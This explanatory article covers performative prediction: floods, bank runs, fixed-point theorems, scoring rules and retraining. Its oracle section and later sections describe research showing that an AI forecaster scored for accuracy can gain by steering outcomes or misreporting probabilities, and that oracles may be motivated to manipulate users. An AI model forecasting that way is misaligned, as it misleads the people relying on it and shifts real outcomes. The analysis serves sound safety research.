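# Whether AI systems can reliably forecast events that their own forecasts would change

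## How a forecast can change the event it predicts

A forecast can change the event it describes when people hear it and act on it. An official who predicts a bank failure, an epidemic or a shortage may well affect what follows, which makes it less clear what it would mean for the prediction to be right. Sociologists and economists have studied this effect for decades with human forecasters in mind. The same difficulty now arises for AI forecasters, which are AI systems that give probabilities or values for future events. Whether such a system can be reliable when its forecasts alter the outcome depends on mathematics, on how developers build and score the system, and on what anyone can observe afterwards.

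### A flood warning and a bank run

On 30 November 2013, forecasters called the duty manager for floods at England's Environment Agency to say they expected a large surge of seawater the following week. The Atlantic storm that would drive the surge still existed only in computer models, he recounts in the agency's *Managing our response to flooding* (2014). The surge arrived on 5 December. The agency sent more than 160,000 warnings to homes and businesses, according to *Flood in United Kingdom*, a notice from the International Charter Space and Major Disasters. Some 18,000 people left their homes, and nobody died in the flooding. A surge of similar size in 1953 came without any warning and killed 307 people on the east coast of England.

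Warnings were not the only reason fewer people died in 2013 than in 1953. Wadey, Haigh and colleagues (2015), in *A comparison of the 31 January–1 February 1953 and 5–6 December 2013*, also point to the poorly maintained sea defences, flimsy post-war housing and bigger waves of 1953. The sea broke through the defences in about 1,200 places in 1953 and in fewer than 50 in 2013. At Immingham, on the Humber estuary, the 2013 tide peaked about 70 centimetres higher than the 1953 one. The forecasters' prediction of the sea level could not affect how high the water rose, but any prediction of how many people would drown could have affected the number who did.

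In the second case, by contrast, the warning may have helped cause the failure it described. On 26 June 2008 Senator Charles Schumer wrote to US regulators that IndyMac, a California savings bank with $32 billion in assets, "could face a failure" unless they acted quickly, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Federal regulators seize crippled IndyMac Bank*. His letters also warned that large withdrawals by depositors could leave the bank in a disastrous position, according to KPBS's *Senator's Warning May Have Doomed IndyMac* (2008). In the 11 business days after the letters became public, depositors withdrew more than $1.3 billion. The bank's federal supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, closed it on 11 July and named the run as the immediate cause in its announcement, *OTS Closes IndyMac Bank and Transfers Operations to FDIC* (2008).

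That account came from an agency with its own conduct to defend. The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of IndyMac Bank, FSB* (2009) faulted the supervisor for acting too late and put the withdrawals at $1.55 billion. It concluded that reckless lending was the underlying cause of the failure and that the run contributed to its timing. IndyMac by then held $10.7 billion of loans it could not sell.

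The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 and illustrated it with a fictitious bank run. He meant a belief that starts out false and provokes behaviour that makes it true, as the handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) recounts. IndyMac fits that definition badly because the belief that the bank was in trouble was true from the start. Under a looser definition that covers more cases, a self-fulfilling forecast helps to bring about what it predicts, and a self-defeating forecast helps to prevent it. Neither term implies that the forecast was the main cause.

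### The response function

A single function can describe both cases. Let p be the probability that a forecaster announces for an event, and let the response function f(p) be the event's true probability once people have heard p. For a five-metre tide, f is flat because the announcement doesn't affect the sea. For drownings, f slopes downward because a higher stated risk sends more people inland, and for the failure of a fragile bank it slopes upward.

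Suppose a bank's chance of failing this month depends on the probability of failure, p, that an analyst announces, according to the invented formula f(p) = 0.1 + 0.6p. If she privately puts the risk at 10% and announces that figure, the risk rises to 16%. If she then announces 16%, it rises to 19.6%. The announced and actual risks are equal at 25%, since f(0.25) = 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.25. A forecast that is still right after it is announced, so that f(p) = p, is called self-consistent, or a fixed point of f.

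Now let f(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p be the chance that somebody in a coastal district drowns when the announced forecast is p. A forecast of 60% lowers the risk to 30%, so the forecast is twice the actual risk even though it worked as a warning. The self-consistent forecast is 40%. A forecaster who wants to be right would announce that number, but one who wants the fewest deaths would announce 100%, because on this formula that lowers the risk to 10%.

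The value f(0) is the probability after an announcement of zero, which may differ from the probability when nobody announces anything. For example, a public assurance that a bank cannot fail might calm its depositors when silence would not. The slope of f depends heavily on the audience. IndyMac had attracted depositors with above-average interest rates, and a bank analyst told KPBS that such customers were much more likely to leave than those of a bank like Wells Fargo. The same letter about a different bank might have led depositors to withdraw very little money.

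Machine learning researchers use the term "performative prediction" for prediction that changes the outcomes or data used to judge it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) reviews 84 works on the subject. One of its examples is a bank whose scoring model marks an applicant as likely to default. The bank charges a higher interest rate to cover the risk, and the extra cost helps push the borrower into default.

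The field's central quantity is the performative risk, PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ). Here θ is the model's settings, ℓ is the penalty for a bad prediction on case z, and E is the average. D(θ) is the distribution of cases that results once people use the model with those settings. Ordinary machine learning treats D as fixed, so developers only have to fit the model to it, but in the performative case changing the model also changes the population it has to predict. D(θ) plays roughly the same role for a population as f(p) does for a single event.

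### Scoring a probability

A single outcome rarely refutes a probability. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain and the day stays dry, the forecast may still have been a good one. Many forecasts together provide more evidence. A forecaster is well calibrated if events to which it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration alone is a weak test, because a forecaster can pass it by always announcing the long-run average. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecast of 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help people decide when to carry an umbrella.

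The Brier score also gives credit for telling one day from another. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. For a forecast of 80%:

- if the event happens, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- if it does not happen, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

A forecaster's overall score is the average over all its questions. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25, whatever happens.

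The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating its true belief, provided the forecast does not affect the outcome. The proof is short. Suppose the forecaster believes that the probability is q and announces p. It expects the score (1 − p)² with probability q and the score p² with probability 1 − q, and the sum simplifies:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

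The second term does not contain p, so the announcement cannot change it. The first term is smallest, at zero, when p = q. A forecaster that believes the probability is 70% expects a score of 0.21 if it announces 70%, and 0.25 if it exaggerates to 90%.

The proof above works only if q stays fixed as p varies. If the announcement changes the probability, f(p) replaces q, both terms depend on what the forecaster announces, and the proof fails. Calibration also becomes harder to interpret. A forecaster that announced 60% in each of a hundred coastal districts like the one above would see drownings in about thirty of them. It would seem to routinely overstate the risk, when the gap arose because people took its advice.

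### How an AI forecaster gets its answers

Specialized computer programs have long forecast things like the weather. Newer AI forecasters answer questions on almost anything, and one of them won the Metaculus Cup, a public forecasting tournament, in September 2026. They are built on large language models, the kind of program that runs chatbots, according to a Hindustan Times article on the win.

AI forecasting systems draw on general knowledge, recent news and a record of past questions. Developers train the underlying model on a very large body of text, from which it learns facts and rough frequencies, such as how often banks fail or how long strikes tend to last. That knowledge stops at the date of the last training text, so developers add a search step that finds current news and gives it to the model. Some systems combine models from several firms, which investigate different parts of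 a question and then debate the answer. Mantic, a British startup, also gives its system paywalled specialist datasets.

Developers can use past questions with recorded outcomes to improve the whole forecasting system. In a backtest, they give the system a snapshot of the information available on some earlier date, ask it about an event that has since happened, and score the answer. They can repeat the backtest on the same questions as often as they like, changing the instructions or data each time and selecting the version that scores best. They can also train the model on the questions directly, adjusting its internal settings to make high-scoring answers more likely.

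It is unclear how much the elaborate additions contribute. The Hindustan Times reported that one man in Texas built the winning system in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, beating four startups with more than $15 million in funding between them. A forecast from a team of top human forecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one AI company charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Other startups sell to hedge funds and governments, whose decisions can change the events being forecast.

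Here, feedback means the recorded outcomes that developers use to train or score a forecaster. Developers can use only the outcomes that were recorded, and those records show what happened after people had acted. Fybish and Susnjak describe hospital models that estimate a patient's chance of returning soon after discharge. If staff give extra care to a patient with a high estimate and the care works, the record shows a high-risk patient who did not return. A developer who retrains the model on such records, without noting who received the extra care, trains it to underestimate the risk that similar patients face without that care. Other outcomes are never recorded. For example, a bank that turns down a loan does not find out whether the applicant would have repaid it.

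An AI forecaster has limited means of learning how people respond to its own forecasts. It can learn that warnings change behaviour from the many accounts of bank runs and evacuations in its training text, but how people would react to its next forecast is a more specific question. Backtests provide no evidence on this, because every outcome in them was settled before the system gave its answer.

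### Oracles

An oracle is an AI system restricted to answering questions. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) studied this design as a response to the worry that an AI far more capable than people could direct the future according to flawed goals. A related paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, argues that confinement removes the physical means of doing harm, such as access to machinery or factories, and leaves persuasion as the main danger. It also argues that a safe oracle should be much easier to specify than a safe AI that acts on its own. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want an autonomous AI to carry their own values, but they could all agree that a safe oracle is one that stays confined and answers accurately. In a mailing-list message headed *Re: Passive AI*, Bostrom also argued that a wise user could begin with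 questions whose answers make the later steps safer. The 2012 paper concluded that an oracle "might be safer than unrestricted AI, but still remains potentially dangerous".

The argument from agreement is weaker for questions about the future. It depends on "answers accurately" being a neutral instruction, but an answer that changes the event also moves money or people, and groups that disagreed about values may disagree about that too. The essay *Dreams of Friendliness* raised an early objection of this kind, asking whether the oracle takes account of what its answers will cause and whether it cares about those consequences as its users do. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017) went further and argued that most oracles would have a motive to manipulate their users through the content of their answers. One proposed remedy is the counterfactual oracle, which is scored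 only when nobody sees its answer. But the problem can arise without a bad motive, as it did with Schumer, whose stated purpose was to get regulators to act before IndyMac failed.

### Three questions to keep apart

People arguing about AI forecasters often conflate three questions: whether a right answer exists, whether the system will give it, and whether anyone could tell if it did not.

Whether a correct forecast exists depends only on the response function f, which gives the event's probability as a function of the forecast. A public forecast p is correct if f(p) = p. If no p satisfies this equation, even a more skilled forecaster can't produce a correct public forecast.

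Whether the system gives that answer depends on what it knows and on how its developers trained or selected it. The analyst in the example above could announce her private 10% because she has not considered the effect of announcing it. A system that understood the effect perfectly might still announce something other than 25% if its training favoured a different number.

For a single event, people see only one announced forecast and one outcome. The outcome gives them some evidence of how likely the event was given that forecast, but none of how likely it would have been given a different one. After IndyMac closed, John Reich, the head of the agency that supervised the bank, raised the question of whether it would have failed without the run and said that nobody would ever know, KPBS reported.

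Flood forecasts are easier to judge, because tide gauges measure the water separately from the casualties. In December 2013 people left about 1,000 homes in Kent, and the flooding there was less widespread than predicted, as Wadey and colleagues note. The evacuation did not affect how far the water spread, so the forecast had overestimated the extent of the flooding.

Medicine often lacks such an independent measurement. Fybish and Susnjak describe models that estimate a patient's chance of dying. A high estimate can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment. If the patient then dies, the forecast counts as correct, and the record is the same whether the illness or withdrawing treatment caused the death.

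## The claim that no public forecast can be right, and the reply that a right one usually exists

Economists argued over whether a correct public forecast can exist long before anyone built an AI forecaster. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, traces the sceptical side to Oskar Morgenstern, who held in his 1928 thesis that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because a public prediction can negate itself. The philosopher Karl Popper later named the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the Oedipus effect, after the king of Greek legend who fulfilled a prophecy by trying to escape it. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, lists both Popper and Morgenstern as sources of the impossibility claim. But the prophecy about Oedipus came true, so the effect alone can't show that public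 forecasts must fail. The argument for impossibility depends on what happens when a forecaster tries to allow for the reaction.

### Correction without end

A more careful forecaster could avoid errors that come from forgetting that people will react to a forecast. The argument that no public forecast can be right is harder to answer when it assumes the forecaster already knows exactly how people will react.

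In the coastal district from the previous section, the chance that somebody drowns is f(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p after an announcement of p. The forecaster knows this formula. She considers announcing 60%, sees that the risk would fall to 30%, and considers announcing 30% instead. But fewer residents would then leave, and the risk would be 45%. If she moves to 45%, the risk becomes 37.5%. Every corrected forecast is also public, so people react to it as they did to the original. Knowing how residents react only lets her see each failure in advance. On this view, a public forecast about people who listen to it can be right only by luck.

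The weak step is the last one. It may be true that correction never ends, but it doesn't follow that every number is wrong. The forecasts in this example run 0.6, 0.3, 0.45, 0.375, 0.4125, and they are closing in on 0.4. A line of algebra shows why:

f(p) − 0.4 = −0.5(p − 0.4)

Each correction halves the forecast's distance from 0.4 and moves the forecast to the other side of it. After ten corrections, the forecast is within 0.0002 of 0.4. A forecaster who knows the formula can skip the corrections and solve p = 0.6 − 0.5p directly.

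### The fixed-point reply

Two 1954 papers, one by Herbert Simon and the other *The Predictability of Social Events* by Grunberg and Modigliani, used a theorem from topology to answer the claim that no public forecast can be right. According to Perdomo, they proved that predictions can influence outcomes and still match them, but did not show how to find such predictions efficiently.

The reply's main assumption is that the response function f is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the announced probability makes only a small change in the true one. The proof for a single probability takes a few lines and uses the function g(p) = f(p) − p, the amount by which the true probability exceeds the announced one.

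- At p = 0, g(0) = f(0), which is zero or more because no probability is negative.
- At p = 1, g(1) = f(1) − 1, which is zero or less because no probability exceeds 1.

Since f is continuous, so is g. By the intermediate value theorem, a continuous function that is at least zero at one end of an interval and at most zero at the other equals zero somewhere in that interval. At that point f(p) = p, so p is a right forecast.

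The right forecasts are the points where the graph of f meets the diagonal, where announced and true probabilities are equal. The graph starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, so if it has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal somewhere. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this result to forecasts of several numbers, such as unemployment and inflation together. Under the theorem, every continuous function from a closed, bounded, convex region (such as a filled square) into itself maps at least one point to itself.

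The proof doesn't assume that people are rational or that the forecast affects them only slightly. It also holds when the process of correction never ends. Suppose f(p) = 1 − p. A forecaster who starts at 60% and keeps correcting will alternate between 60% and 40%, as the sceptic predicts, but a forecast of 50% would have been right. The sceptical argument therefore shows that this method can fail. Whether the forecaster has a better one depends on how much she knows about f, and the theorem assumes nothing about that.

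### When officials act at a threshold

Continuity is plausible when a forecast reaches thousands of people who worry at different levels of risk, because a few more of them act each time the announced risk rises by a point. Continuity is much less plausible when one office decides for everyone under a written rule.

Suppose officials evacuate a district only if the announced risk is at least 50%. The risk is 90% if they do nothing and 10% if they evacuate, so f(p), the actual risk after a forecast of p, is 0.9 for every p below 0.5 and 0.1 from 0.5 upward. A right forecast below 0.5 would have to equal 0.9, and one at or above 0.5 would have to equal 0.1, so no forecast can be right. At 0.5, f(p) jumps from above p to below it without ever equaling p. The forecaster's smallest possible error is 40 percentage points, which comes from announcing exactly 50%.

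*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a starker, stylised example from the Covid-19 pandemic. Policymakers impose social distancing only when the forecast probability of many infections is above one half, and distancing always works. A forecast above one half therefore leads to few infections, and any other forecast leads to many. Forecasters sometimes call this problem the prophet's dilemma.

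When f jumps, whether a right forecast must exist depends on the direction of the jump. If a bank's depositors all withdraw their money when the announced risk of failure is at least 50%, f could be 0.1 below that threshold and 0.9 from there up. Forecasts of 10% and 90% would then both be right. If f never falls as p rises, as with self-fulfilling forecasts, at least one right forecast exists even when f has jumps. The curve has to get from above the diagonal to below it, and an upward jump can't take it across in that direction. This is a case of the Knaster–Tarski theorem, which Heitzig uses in place of Brouwer's because it requires that f never falls, not that it is continuous. If f never rises, as with self-defeating forecasts, at most one forecast can be right, and a jump at a threshold can leave none.

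Thresholds are common. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) notes that public schools often help students whose forecast chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. It cites research on Wisconsin schools that found a jump in students' actual chance of graduating at that cutoff. A companion paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026), adds that researchers have seen the same thing in medicine and online search, and calls the usual assumption that a forecast's influence is weak and smooth "patently false in practice".

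But a threshold rules out a right forecast for only some people. Suppose a school helps every student whose forecast chance of graduating is below 70%. No forecast is right for a student who has a 60% chance without help and an 80% chance with it. If the forecast is below 70%, the school helps and the chance is 80%. Otherwise, the school does nothing and the chance is 60%. For a student whose chances are 40% without help and 60% with it, however, a forecast of 60% is right, because the student then gets the help that makes the forecast true. For a student with an 85% chance without help, a forecast of 85% is right. A right forecast is impossible only for students whose chances are below the cutoff without help but not with it. They may be a small share of the school, although a school that wants its help to make a difference has reason to set the cutoff where there are many of them.

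Economists have also disagreed about how far the 1954 result extends. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied it in a model of a whole market economy under uncertainty. He found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it draws on a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still held that at least one correct prediction "conceptually" exists in most cases of self-defeating public predictions. The two positions are compatible. Whether a correct prediction exists in "most cases" depends on which responses count as typical, which neither theorem establishes.

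### Randomising the response or the forecast

Randomness in how people respond can restore the missing forecast if their chance of acting changes gradually with the announced risk. Suppose the officials in the evacuation example become gradually more likely to act as that risk rises from 40% to 60%, with an even chance at 50%. The response function no longer jumps, and 50% is now right, since an even chance of a 90% risk and a 10% risk comes to 50%. Randomness would not help if officials evacuated with 80% probability at or above the old threshold and never below it, because f would still fall from 0.9 to 0.26 at the threshold.

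The new right forecast is hard to reach by correction, because f is very steep around it. A forecaster who announces 49%, one point away from the right forecast, finds that the true risk is 54%. Announcing 54% instead changes the risk to 34%, announcing 34% changes it to 90%, and from then on the forecasts alternate between 90% and 10%.

Uncertainty about the threshold has a similar effect on the forecaster's beliefs. If she knows that officials have a fixed cutoff between 40% and 60% but thinks every value in that range is equally likely, a forecast of 50% is self-consistent given what she knows. The actual risk after she announces it will be either 90% or 10%. Her forecasts can therefore be well calibrated across many districts with different cutoffs, even though each one is 40 percentage points from the actual risk.

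The forecaster can also randomise her own announcements. In the original threshold example, suppose she tosses a coin and announces 49% on heads and 50% on tails. Nobody evacuates after a forecast of 49%, so the risk is 90%, but the officials act after a forecast of 50%, which lowers the risk to 10%. Anyone who groups her forecasts as "about 50%" will see the event happen half the time and conclude that she is well calibrated, even though each forecast is wrong by about 40 points.

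Perdomo's theorem works in roughly this way for forecasters who learn over many rounds, and it requires no continuity in how people respond. He shows that certain learning algorithms produce randomised forecasts whose average error, both overall and within groups of cases, shrinks in proportion to 1/√n after n observations. This holds for any finite collection of tests that vary continuously with the forecast. The coin-tosser above would fail a test that treated 49% and 50% as entirely different forecasts, but a continuous test can't separate two numbers that lie arbitrarily close together. Perdomo presents the result as a modern answer to Morgenstern. It answers him for averages over many cases, but the threshold problem is unchanged for a single bank or flood, where the public hears one number and acts on it.

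### Retraining on the outcomes a model has influenced

When a model's forecasts drift away from the outcomes, developers usually retrain it on recent data. If the model itself caused the drift, the new version will cause another one. The developers are then making the same repeated corrections as the coastal forecaster, but for a whole population instead of one event. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out when retraining eventually stops changing the model.

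They distinguish two things a developer might want. A model is performatively optimal if no other settings θ give a lower performative risk, PR(θ), which is the average penalty on the cases that result from using the model. A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the cases that its own use produces:

θ_PS = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ_PS)

A stable model, θ_PS, performs at least as well as any other setting when all are tested on D(θ_PS), the distribution of cases that the stable model produces. If developers retrain it on data from that distribution, they get the same model back, so stability is the counterpart of a self-consistent forecast.

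One of their examples shows that a stable model need not be optimal. Each case has a feature x that is either +1 or −1. The model predicts an event with probability 0.5 + θx, and the true probability is 0.5 + μx + εθx, where ε measures how strongly the prediction affects the event. The stable value of θ is μ/(1 − ε), and the optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ and ε both at 0.2, the stable model predicts 75% for cases with x = +1, and the event happens 75% of the time. The optimal model predicts 83%, and the event happens 77% of the time. The optimal model is wrong but has a lower expected squared error, 0.183 against 0.188, because its exaggerated prediction makes the outcome slightly easier to predict.

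Perdomo and colleagues' main theorem gives a condition under which repeated retraining converges to a single stable model. It involves three quantities:

- The sensitivity ε limits how far the distribution of cases can move when the settings change by one unit.
- The strong convexity γ is the least amount by which the penalty curves upward as the settings move. A larger γ fixes the best settings more firmly.
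- The smoothness β limits how quickly the slope of the penalty changes when the settings or the data change.

One round of retraining leaves two versions of the model at most εβ/γ times as far apart as they were. When ε < γ/β, this factor is below 1, so the gap shrinks every round and retraining converges to the same model from any starting point. For a single probability scored by squared error, β and γ are equal and ε is the steepest slope of f, ignoring sign, so the condition is that this slope be less than 1. The coastal formula 0.6 − 0.5p meets the condition, since its slope has size 0.5, but 1 − p just fails at exactly 1.

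The condition cannot be weakened much. Perdomo and colleagues give examples in which retraining never converges once ε reaches γ/β. In another of their examples, the penalty is not strongly convex, and retraining alternates between 1 and −1 for ever, however weak the model's influence. They also describe a threshold response, much like the Covid example, that has no stable model, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0.

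### Finding a stable model

Stable models exist under much weaker conditions than those under which retraining finds them. Perdomo and colleagues prove that one exists whenever the sensitivity is finite, the penalty is convex and continuous, and the settings lie in a closed and bounded region. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that finding an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete once the influence of predictions is even slightly stronger than the retraining condition allows. Problems in this class always have a solution, but computer scientists doubt that any efficient method can find one in general. The best-known of these problems is finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in a game where no player gains by changing only their own strategy.

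This difficulty grows with the number of settings, but it does not affect a forecast of a single probability when the true risk responds continuously to the forecast. A forecaster could announce 50%, check whether the true risk was higher or lower, move to the middle of the half that must contain a right answer, and repeat. Ten announcements would locate a right answer to within a thousandth. But to learn the true risk after each announcement, she would need many similar districts that had all heard the same number.

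Allowing randomness makes the larger problem easier. Farina and Perdomo proved that developers can always reach a stable mixture, in which the system picks one of several models at random for each use and no single model would have done better on the resulting data. This holds for any response, including thresholds. Their companion paper reduced the number of models developers have to deploy to roughly d log(1/δ), where d is the number of settings and δ is the tolerated error. It also showed that when performative effects are weak enough, the average of the models in the mixture is itself stable, so developers can drop the randomness. These results assume a convex penalty, and they look less encouraging for large models. By the same paper's estimate, a large social media platform may be able to release a new model only a few dozen times a year, which would be enough for a model with a handful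 of settings but not for a large language model with billions.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains why researchers have nonetheless concentrated on stable models. Developers can check whether a model is stable using only the data it has produced. To check whether it is optimal, they would have to compare it with every alternative, each judged on the data that alternative would have produced.

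The survey also raises doubts about how much of the theory applies in practice. Traffic adjusts to a new navigation system within hours, but loan applicants may take years to adjust to a new scoring model, and a model retrained sooner is fitted to behavior that is still changing. The standard framework also assumes that people respond to each model as if it were the first, but residents who have heard three conflicting flood warnings in a week are unlikely to do so. According to the survey, no known study had built a dataset by releasing a series of models and recording how the population changed after each. Researchers instead test their methods on responses that they have wholly or partly invented. The convergence theorems are mathematically sound, but there is little evidence on how often real populations meet their conditions.

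### Several right answers, and bad ones

More than one forecast can be right. Heitzig imagines a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will read the answer. A forecast of 10% scares them off, which makes 10% correct. A forecast of 90% attracts enough money and effort to make 90% correct. A forecast of 80% would also be correct, but it is unstable. Because all three are accurate, the oracle needs some other rule to choose among them, and that rule partly decides the company's future.

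A correct forecast can still have bad consequences. A forecast of death that leads doctors to withdraw treatment may be self-consistent. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can pass every calibration test and still explain none of the variation in outcomes and have the highest performative risk of any model in the comparison. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), a study of how to minimise performative risk, shows that even when retraining converges to the only stable model, that model can have the highest performative risk of all.

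If a public forecast p gives a bank a failure probability of f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p, the only right forecast is 50%. Because the slope is below 1, repeatedly correcting the forecast leads to 50% from any starting point. That forecast is no more informative than a coin toss, and it leaves the bank five times as likely to fail as it would be after a false announcement that the risk was zero.

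## Why scoring for accuracy may reward steering the outcome

A forecaster that chose its announcements only to get the best expected Brier score would announce either 0% or 100% for that bank. Under the formula f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p, those two announcements tie for the best expected score, and 50% has the worst. The bank's chance of failing would be 10% after an announcement of 0% and 90% after an announcement of 100%.

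### Two ways to lower the loss

When the announcement affects the event, f(p) replaces the fixed probability q in the earlier formula for the expected Brier score, so the expected loss is:

L(p) = (p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p))

The first term is the squared gap between the announced and true probabilities. The second measures how uncertain the event is. It peaks at 0.25 when the true probability is 50% and falls to zero when the outcome is certain. A forecaster that can influence the event can also reduce the second term, by making the event easier to predict.

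In the coastal district, where f(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p, the expected loss is 0.6 − 1.7p + 2p². It is lowest at p = 0.425, where the true probability is 0.3875, so the forecaster scores best by announcing 42.5% rather than the self-consistent 40%. Overstating the danger sends a few more people inland, which moves the risk further from 50% and makes the outcome more predictable. The inaccuracy adds 0.0014 to the expected loss, but the greater predictability reduces it by 0.0027, so it falls from 0.24 to 0.23875.

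Setting the slope of L to zero gives a general rule for any smooth response function whose best-scoring announcement lies strictly between 0 and 1:

p − f(p) = f′(p)(p − ½)

Here f′(p) is the slope of f at p. The forecaster's error equals that slope multiplied by the announcement's distance from 50%. The best-scoring announcement is further from 50% than the true probability if the event is self-fulfilling, and closer if it is self-defeating, as on the coast. The error is zero only if the slope is zero or the announcement is exactly 50%.

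Stronger influence can make the distortion much larger. When f is a straight line with a slope of more than one half, the best-scoring announcement is always 0% or 100%. For the analyst whose bank had f(p) = 0.1 + 0.6p, the self-consistent forecast of 25% has an expected loss of 0.1875. If she announces a 0% risk of failure, the true risk is 10% and her expected loss falls to 0.1. The false forecast also helps the bank, but the score doesn't take that into account.

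A forecaster can also steer the outcome without misreporting anything. Suppose 5% and 99% are both self-consistent forecasts of the chance that a bank fails. The first term of the loss is zero for both, so the expected loss is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 for the 5% forecast and 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 for the 99% forecast. The 99% forecast has about a fifth of the expected loss because a near-certain failure is easier to predict than a probable survival. If the two forecasts were 1% and 95%, the 1% forecast would have the lower expected loss, and scoring for accuracy would favour keeping the bank open.

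### How large the error can be

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, examined whether a different scoring rule would avoid the problem. They considered strictly proper rules, under which an honest report scores better on average than any false one when the forecast has no influence. They proved that for every such rule and every forecast strictly between 0 and 1, there is a response function f that makes that forecast the only self-consistent one, yet a different forecast scores better on average. This can happen even when the slope of f stays below 1, so that changing the forecast changes the event's probability by a smaller amount.

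Such response functions are common. Oesterheld and colleagues also proved that if f is drawn at random from a broad family of smooth functions, the best-scoring announcement has zero chance of being self-consistent, leaving aside announcements of 0% and 100%. For the Brier score, this follows from the rule above, because a self-consistent announcement could score best only if the slope of f there were exactly zero or the announcement were exactly 50%.

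Their bank-run example combines both kinds of steering. A newspaper's AI publishes a probability p of a run, and readers' reactions make the true probability f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9). The self-consistent forecasts, where f(p) = p, are 10%, 60% and 90%. Under the Brier score, 10% and 90% each have an expected loss of 0.09, and 60% has an expected loss of 0.24. Announcing that a run is certain makes the true probability 94.6% and gives a lower expected loss than any of them, 0.054.

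The size of the error depends on how strongly the forecast affects the event. For a yes-or-no question under the Brier score, Oesterheld and colleagues derived an upper bound on the error equal to half the steepest slope of f, the function that relates the announced probability to the true one. If a one-point rise in the announced probability never moves the true probability by more than 0.2 points, the best-scoring announcement is at most 10 points from the true probability and at most 12.5 points from the self-consistent forecast. The logarithmic score, whose penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, has a tighter bound on the error of about 4.5 points in the same case. Developers use this score to train language models to predict text.

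Oesterheld and colleagues ran simulations to see how close errors come to these limits. For yes-or-no questions, they used straight-line response functions with slopes from 0 to 1. The worst errors reached the theoretical limit for slopes up to one half. They shrank for steeper slopes because a forecaster cannot exaggerate a probability beyond 100%, and because almost any announced probability is nearly correct when the slope is close to 1.

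They also generated 1,000 random response functions for questions with five possible outcomes, and 948 of these gave a result within two minutes. The best-scoring forecast was an average distance of 0.10 from the truth, which could mean overstating one outcome's probability by seven percentage points and understating another's by the same amount. The errors were usually well below the theoretical bound, and they depended more on where the self-consistent forecast lay than on how strong the forecaster's influence was.

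All these results describe a forecaster that knows f and picks the announcement that scores best. The response functions in the simulations were invented, so the results show how far such a forecaster could go wrong but not how often a real one does. The reward for steering may also be too small to detect in training. In the coast example, a developer comparing announcements of 40% and 42.5% would need nearly 10,000 outcomes under each before the expected difference in average score was as large as its standard error. The effect of the false assurance about the analyst's bank would be detectable with far fewer outcomes.

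### Changing the score

A developer who knows a limit on the slope of f can do better than the Brier score on yes-or-no questions. Oesterheld and colleagues constructed rules that keep the error below any chosen level by making accuracy count exponentially more as the announced probability rises. If the slope can be as high as 1 and the tolerated error is 0.7 percentage points, their formula makes accuracy about 130,000 times more important near a probability of two thirds than near one half. A model trained that way might learn very little about events with even odds. Oesterheld and colleagues also proved that any rule with the same guarantee must vary the importance of accuracy in a similar way.

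With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for a given limit on the response function's slope. A forecast about two outcomes can change only by raising or lowering one probability and adjusting the other to match, but a forecast about three can also shift among probability distributions that would earn the same expected score if they were true. A small misreport of this second kind loses the forecaster little expected score, and under some response functions the forecaster benefits because the misreport makes the event more predictable.

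Audits are another possible remedy. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, modelled an expert whose forecast moves the true probability towards the forecast, and who is penalised if an audit exposes a misreport. Suppose an event has a 70% chance before the forecast, and the true probability moves a fifth of the way towards whatever the expert announces. With no audits, an expert paid by the Brier score does best to announce about 77%. Larger penalties bring the best announcement closer to 70%, but no finite penalty brings it all the way. If the expert instead receives a flat fee and faces only the audit penalty, the best strategy is to report honestly. But the auditor has to be more likely to catch larger misreports, which requires some knowledge of the right answer, and Chan left open how anyone would impose such a penalty on an algorithm.

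Boeken and colleagues proposed removing the uncertainty term from the loss altogether. This requires several outcomes that follow the same announcement. If the event happens in a fraction r of n cases, the forecaster's loss is:

(r − p)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1)

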